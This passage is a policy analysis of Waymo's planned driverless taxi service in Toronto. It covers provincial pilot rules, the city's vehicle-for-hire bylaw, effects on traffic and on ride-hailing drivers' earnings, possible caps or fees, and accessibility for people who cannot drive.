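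Waymo could easily cover the required distance, since it drove almost 100 times as far with safety drivers in 2019 alone, but the two-year requirement would be an obstacle. If Waymo began supervised testing in the fall of 2026, as it planned, it could not start driverless testing until the fall of 2028, which would leave it a few months at most to meet its target for first riders.

Another truck rule would affect Waymo's remote assistance if the ministry adopted it for cars. A driverless truck must have an assistant, either in the truck or elsewhere in Ontario, who meets the program's requirements for drivers. The assistant may give the truck guidance or stop it but may not steer it remotely in normal driving. Waymo's remote staff work in much the same way, though the agent who misjudged a school bus in Austin was in Michigan. The rule would also clarify what "monitor and control" means in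 the present pilot.

A loaded truck can do far more damage than a car, so Ontario has a reason to be stricter with trucks. But robotaxis will spend more time among pedestrians, and the staged approach would suit them well. Waymo could start its driverless testing on streets without streetcars and add Queen Street once its supervised cars had shown that they stop behind a streetcar with open doors.

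The truck conditions also give cities a small role. A municipality can recommend restrictions on roads it controls if it has evidence that they are needed for safety, and the ministry will consider them. If the ministry agrees, a driver has to take over on those streets. Toronto would still have no veto, but it would have a formal way to advise the ministry.

British Columbia has been more cautious than Ontario. According to Osler's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Canadian law firm's overview, the province brought in legislation in 2024 to prohibit vehicles at Level 3 and above on public roads unless it specifically authorizes them. As of February 2026, it had announced no plans for a pilot. Ontario's regulation also begins with a ban, so the legal difference is that Ontario has made an exception for testing. Manitoba issues permits for testing, and Quebec lets the public drive Level 3 cars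 that are legal for sale in Canada.

### Who decides what

| Government | What it controls | What it would have to decide for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Safety standards for vehicles made in or imported into Canada, and exemptions from them | Whether to exempt any model that does not meet the standards |
| Ontario | Road use, drivers, insurance, liability and traffic law | What follows the pilot, how safe the cars must be and whether companies may charge fares |
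| City of Toronto | Licences for taxi and ride-hailing businesses, and most curb space | Whether it can license a company with no drivers, and on what terms |

The federal government has been able to grant limited exemptions for automated vehicles since 2018, when Parliament amended the Motor Vehicle Safety Act. Waymo's Jaguars are ordinary production cars with steering wheels and pedals, so they probably raise few federal questions, though a future model without those controls would raise more difficult ones. Meeting the federal standards would not show that a car's software can drive safely past a streetcar stop, and judging that is a matter for Ontario.

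The City of Toronto Act, 2006, lets the city license and regulate businesses, according to a 2025 city bylaw. The city's rules for taxis and ride-hailing are in *Toronto Municipal Code Chapter 546, Licensing of Vehicles-for-Hire* (2024). Chapter 546 calls companies such as Uber "private transportation companies" and defines them broadly enough to include anyone who "in any manner" offers rides in a private vehicle for hire. Waymo appears to fit that definition, so it would probably need a city licence before selling rides.

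It is less clear whether Waymo could comply with the rest of the bylaw. The June 2024 version requires every ride-hailing driver to have a city licence, a full Ontario driver's licence and, in most cases, three years of driving history, and to be able to communicate in English. Software cannot meet these requirements. The rules could be read as applying only when there is a driver, in which case Waymo would need only a company licence. They could also be read as requiring a licensed driver for every ride, in which case no driverless service could comply. The city could then refuse Waymo a licence, because it may do so when a business would breach the bylaw.

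The first reading seems closer to the text, which specifies what a company must check about "any individual" who provides rides but does not require every car to have a driver. But the council that passed the bylaw in 2016 was thinking of Uber's drivers, and a court might disagree with that reading. Council could settle the question by amending the bylaw to set separate terms for driverless cars.

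A licence would give the city much of the information and influence it lacks under the provincial pilot. The city could demand trip records for transportation planning, usually within 30 days. It could audit a new company at random during the first six months, and suspend its licence for up to 14 days without a hearing if the service posed an immediate danger. The bylaw also stops ride-hailing companies from forcing disputes into arbitration, which would matter to an injured passenger. But these powers apply to a business that sells rides, so they would be of little use to the city during testing. The province could also override them, because a city bylaw has no effect where it conflicts with a provincial law or regulation.

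Toronto's new council was due to first meet on 18 November, according to *Robotaxi and data centre lobbying set the stage for Council's next term* (Elliott, 2026). Waymo had kept lobbying city hall during the month of the election. By early December, neither council nor city staff appeared to have announced any rules for robotaxis.

The last known proposal came before the election, on 29 July, when councillor Dianne Saxe moved that transportation staff start work on a curb management strategy that accounts for automated vehicles, and report on their progress in 2027. Saxe (2026) wrote in *Planning for Curbside Management when Autonomous Vehicles Arrive* that councillors were already getting complaints about a shortage of loading space. It is unclear whether council adopted the motion. Even if it did, a progress report in 2027 would leave little time to put a strategy into effect before Waymo's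 first rides.

### Would robotaxis make traffic worse?

McGrath, writing for the public broadcaster TVO, argues that Waymo will cause traffic problems in Toronto "even if everything goes well". Its cars would add to traffic in an already congested downtown, where electric, driverless cars take up as much space as any others. They also drive more cautiously than most people, which infuriates the drivers behind them, and some would be empty. Alex Ferworn, a computer scientist at Toronto Metropolitan University, also asked about empty cars in an interview that CP24 published in April: "Do they just circle?"

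Data from California support the concern about empty cars. Waymo's cars there drive almost half their miles without a rider, so a car covers about 9.6 kilometres to provide a 5-kilometre ride. Ride-hailing cars in California drove about 39 percent of their miles without a passenger in 2018, according to the California Air Resources Board, or about 8.1 kilometres for the same ride. Someone driving their own car would cover 5 kilometres plus any distance spent looking for parking, and a subway rider would add no car to the road.

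Waymo's effect on traffic therefore depends mostly on how its riders would otherwise have travelled. Total driving rises by about 18 percent for trips that replace an Uber ride, and nearly doubles for trips that riders would have driven themselves. The effect also depends on when and where the cars drive, since an empty car returning to a depot at 2 a.m. doesn't delay anyone.

The size of the fleet matters just as much, as San Francisco's experience with ride-hailing suggests. Erhardt and colleagues estimated in *Science Advances* in 2019 that weekday traffic delay there rose by 62 percent between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by only 22 percent without ride-hailing. By 2016, the city had as many as 5,700 ride-hailing cars on its streets at busy times. The "scores" of Waymo cars that McGrath expects in Toronto would be one or two percent of that number, too few to affect average travel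 times, though one stopped on a streetcar track could still delay hundreds of people. A fleet of more than 1,200, as Bloomberg estimates for San Francisco, could have a noticeable effect unless it mostly replaced ride-hailing cars.

Toronto's figures are more encouraging than McGrath's argument might suggest. The city's congestion plan for 2026 to 2028 attributes some of the pressure on roads to the growing number of ride-hailing trips, but also reports that congestion and travel times fell somewhat in 2025. Over the same period, the city was charging builders and others for occupying lanes, deploying more traffic agents and improving its signals. The timing does not prove that these measures worked, but it suggests that traffic can improve while ride-hailing grows.

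Robotaxis also take up curb space. In the Streetsblog opinion piece *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026), a Los Angeles resident describes seeing automated vehicles stop in traffic lanes, idle in no-stopping zones and sit in metered spaces without paying. These are one person's observations, but they match the complaints about bicycle lanes in San Francisco. Toronto could address these problems with loading zones and fees.

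Waymo says its service will "complement" Toronto's transit network and its walkable and bikeable neighbourhoods, but it gives no figures for this on its Toronto page. The claim is plausible for some trips, such as a ride home from a suburban station when buses run less often, but less plausible for a short trip along a downtown subway line. The city could test it by asking riders how they would otherwise have travelled and by using trip records to count rides that begin or end at stations.

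### A cap or a fee

McGrath suggests that the city limit the number of robotaxis in the most congested areas at the busiest times, or charge them a fee through its power to license ride-hailing. A cap would limit the number of cars more reliably than a fee, but it would apply when demand is highest, so waits would be longer and customers would complain.

A cap could also end up in court. Council has already dropped one cap on ride-hailing drivers. It voted unanimously to do so as a lawsuit from Uber loomed, according to Khan's *Toronto council passes motion to rescind rideshare drivers cap*. In November 2024, staff proposed a new limit of 80,429 driver licences in the City of Toronto's *2024 Review of the Vehicle-for-Hire By-law and Industry* (2024). A limit of that kind would not restrict Waymo because it applies to drivers, so the city would have to limit the number of cars to cap robotaxis.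 The proposal also exempted zero-emission vehicles, and Waymo's cars are electric.

A fee could target empty driving. At California's rate, a 5-kilometre ride comes with about 4.6 empty kilometres. An illustrative charge of 25 cents per empty kilometre would add about $1.15 to the cost of the ride, and Waymo could reduce the charge by parking its cars between fares. A flat fee of $1.15 a trip would raise the same money but give the company no reason to cut empty driving. San Francisco voters approved a tax on ride-hailing and driverless fares in 2019. The City of Toronto's *Transportation System Efficiency* (2019), part of its plan for automated vehicles, already listed regulation and pricing among the tools for discouraging cars with few people in them.

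The province could override either measure, as it has overridden the city on bicycle lanes and speed enforcement. McGrath notes that Ontario successfully argued in the Court of Appeal that putting more cars on the road was its policy. But he suspects that angry motorists who have the premier's phone number could threaten Waymo more than city council does. If he is right, the province might welcome a city fee that kept robotaxis out of drivers' way.

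### Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Toronto had issued 80,429 ride-hailing licences by 1 December 2024, not counting taxi drivers, according to blogTO's *Rideshare driver speaks out against Toronto's new cap on Uber and Lyft* (2024). Few of the licence holders can be driving full time, because 200,000 ride-hailing trips a day would average only about 2.5 per licence. The 200,000 is a round figure I have assumed, somewhat above what city staff counted in 2019.

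Drivers and their unions have played little part in the public debate about Waymo's arrival. Mayor Olivia Chow and campaigners such as Khasir have mostly spoken for them. Drivers may not agree on the remedy. The driver in blogTO's story called the city's proposed cap on licences "disappointing", although a cap would protect existing drivers from new competition.

Each of Waymo's American cars provides about 20 paid rides a day, or 140 a week, by FutureSearch's estimate. A full-time driver who completes two rides an hour for 40 hours provides 80. By this rough measure, one robotaxi can do the work of about 1.75 full-time drivers, and a fleet of 1,000 would do the work of 1,750. Waymo's half a million weekly rides in the United States equal the work of more than 6,000 full-time drivers.

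These are upper limits on the work drivers would lose, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken transit or stayed home. The actual effect on drivers in American cities is hard to isolate because fares, total demand and the number of people driving for Uber and Lyft change at the same time.

In Toronto the loss would probably show up first as lower earnings. Ride-hailing companies pay drivers by the trip, so drivers would earn less as they waited longer between fares. If 1,000 robotaxis took 20,000 of the city's 200,000 daily trips, drivers would share 10 percent fewer trips. Nobody would have lost a job in the usual sense, but average earnings would fall by about a tenth unless some drivers quit or fares rose. That would fail Chow's condition that Waymo not push down wages, even if the company met her condition about jobs. It could happen even during the long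 coexistence that Uber Canada predicted to Casaletto.

McLauchlan reported that Waymo and its partners have promised "hundreds of roles". Several hundred permanent jobs could outweigh the work drivers would lose to a fleet of 100 cars, but probably not the work they would lose to 1,000, unless the number of jobs grew with the fleet. The new jobs may also go to different people, since a mechanic's job in a depot is little help to a driver who chose ride-hailing for the flexible hours.

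The city could ask Waymo for the number of permanent local jobs per car, and track the number of trips per active ride-hailing driver before and after the service opens. If the province did not object, council could also create a fund to compensate drivers who lose income to robotaxis. The city's bylaw already provides for a similar fund, paid for by charges on taxi and ride-hailing businesses, that supports the drivers and owners of wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

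### People who cannot drive

Waymo says it can give more independence to people who cannot drive because of a disability. The benefit is clearest for blind people. Toronto's bylaw bars taxi and ride-hailing businesses from refusing passengers because they have a service animal, but a blind person who is turned away has to complain and prove the refusal. A driverless car would remove the risk of a driver refusing a guide dog, but it would need another way to help a blind passenger find the right car and door.

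Wheelchair users may gain much less. Some can move to an ordinary seat and fold their chair, but others need a ramp and a way to secure the chair, and the Jaguars now in Toronto have neither. The bylaw requires drivers of accessible taxis to tell passengers that they have arrived, help them when asked and handle mobility aids safely. Waymo would have to provide that help without a driver or send a car that has one.

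Price and service area will also determine who benefits. Many people with disabilities have low incomes, and Waymo has tended to charge more than Uber. A downtown service would not help people in parts of Scarborough with infrequent buses, who might need it more. Older people, who are more likely to have given up driving, were the least enthusiastic about driverless rides in the November poll.

The bylaw already requires ride-hailing companies in Toronto to offer accessible service. When council decides how to license a company without drivers, it could require that a share of the cars be wheelchair-accessible from the first day of paid rides and set a maximum wait for them. Waymo would need to know about these requirements early, because it has to choose its Toronto vehicles well before 2028.
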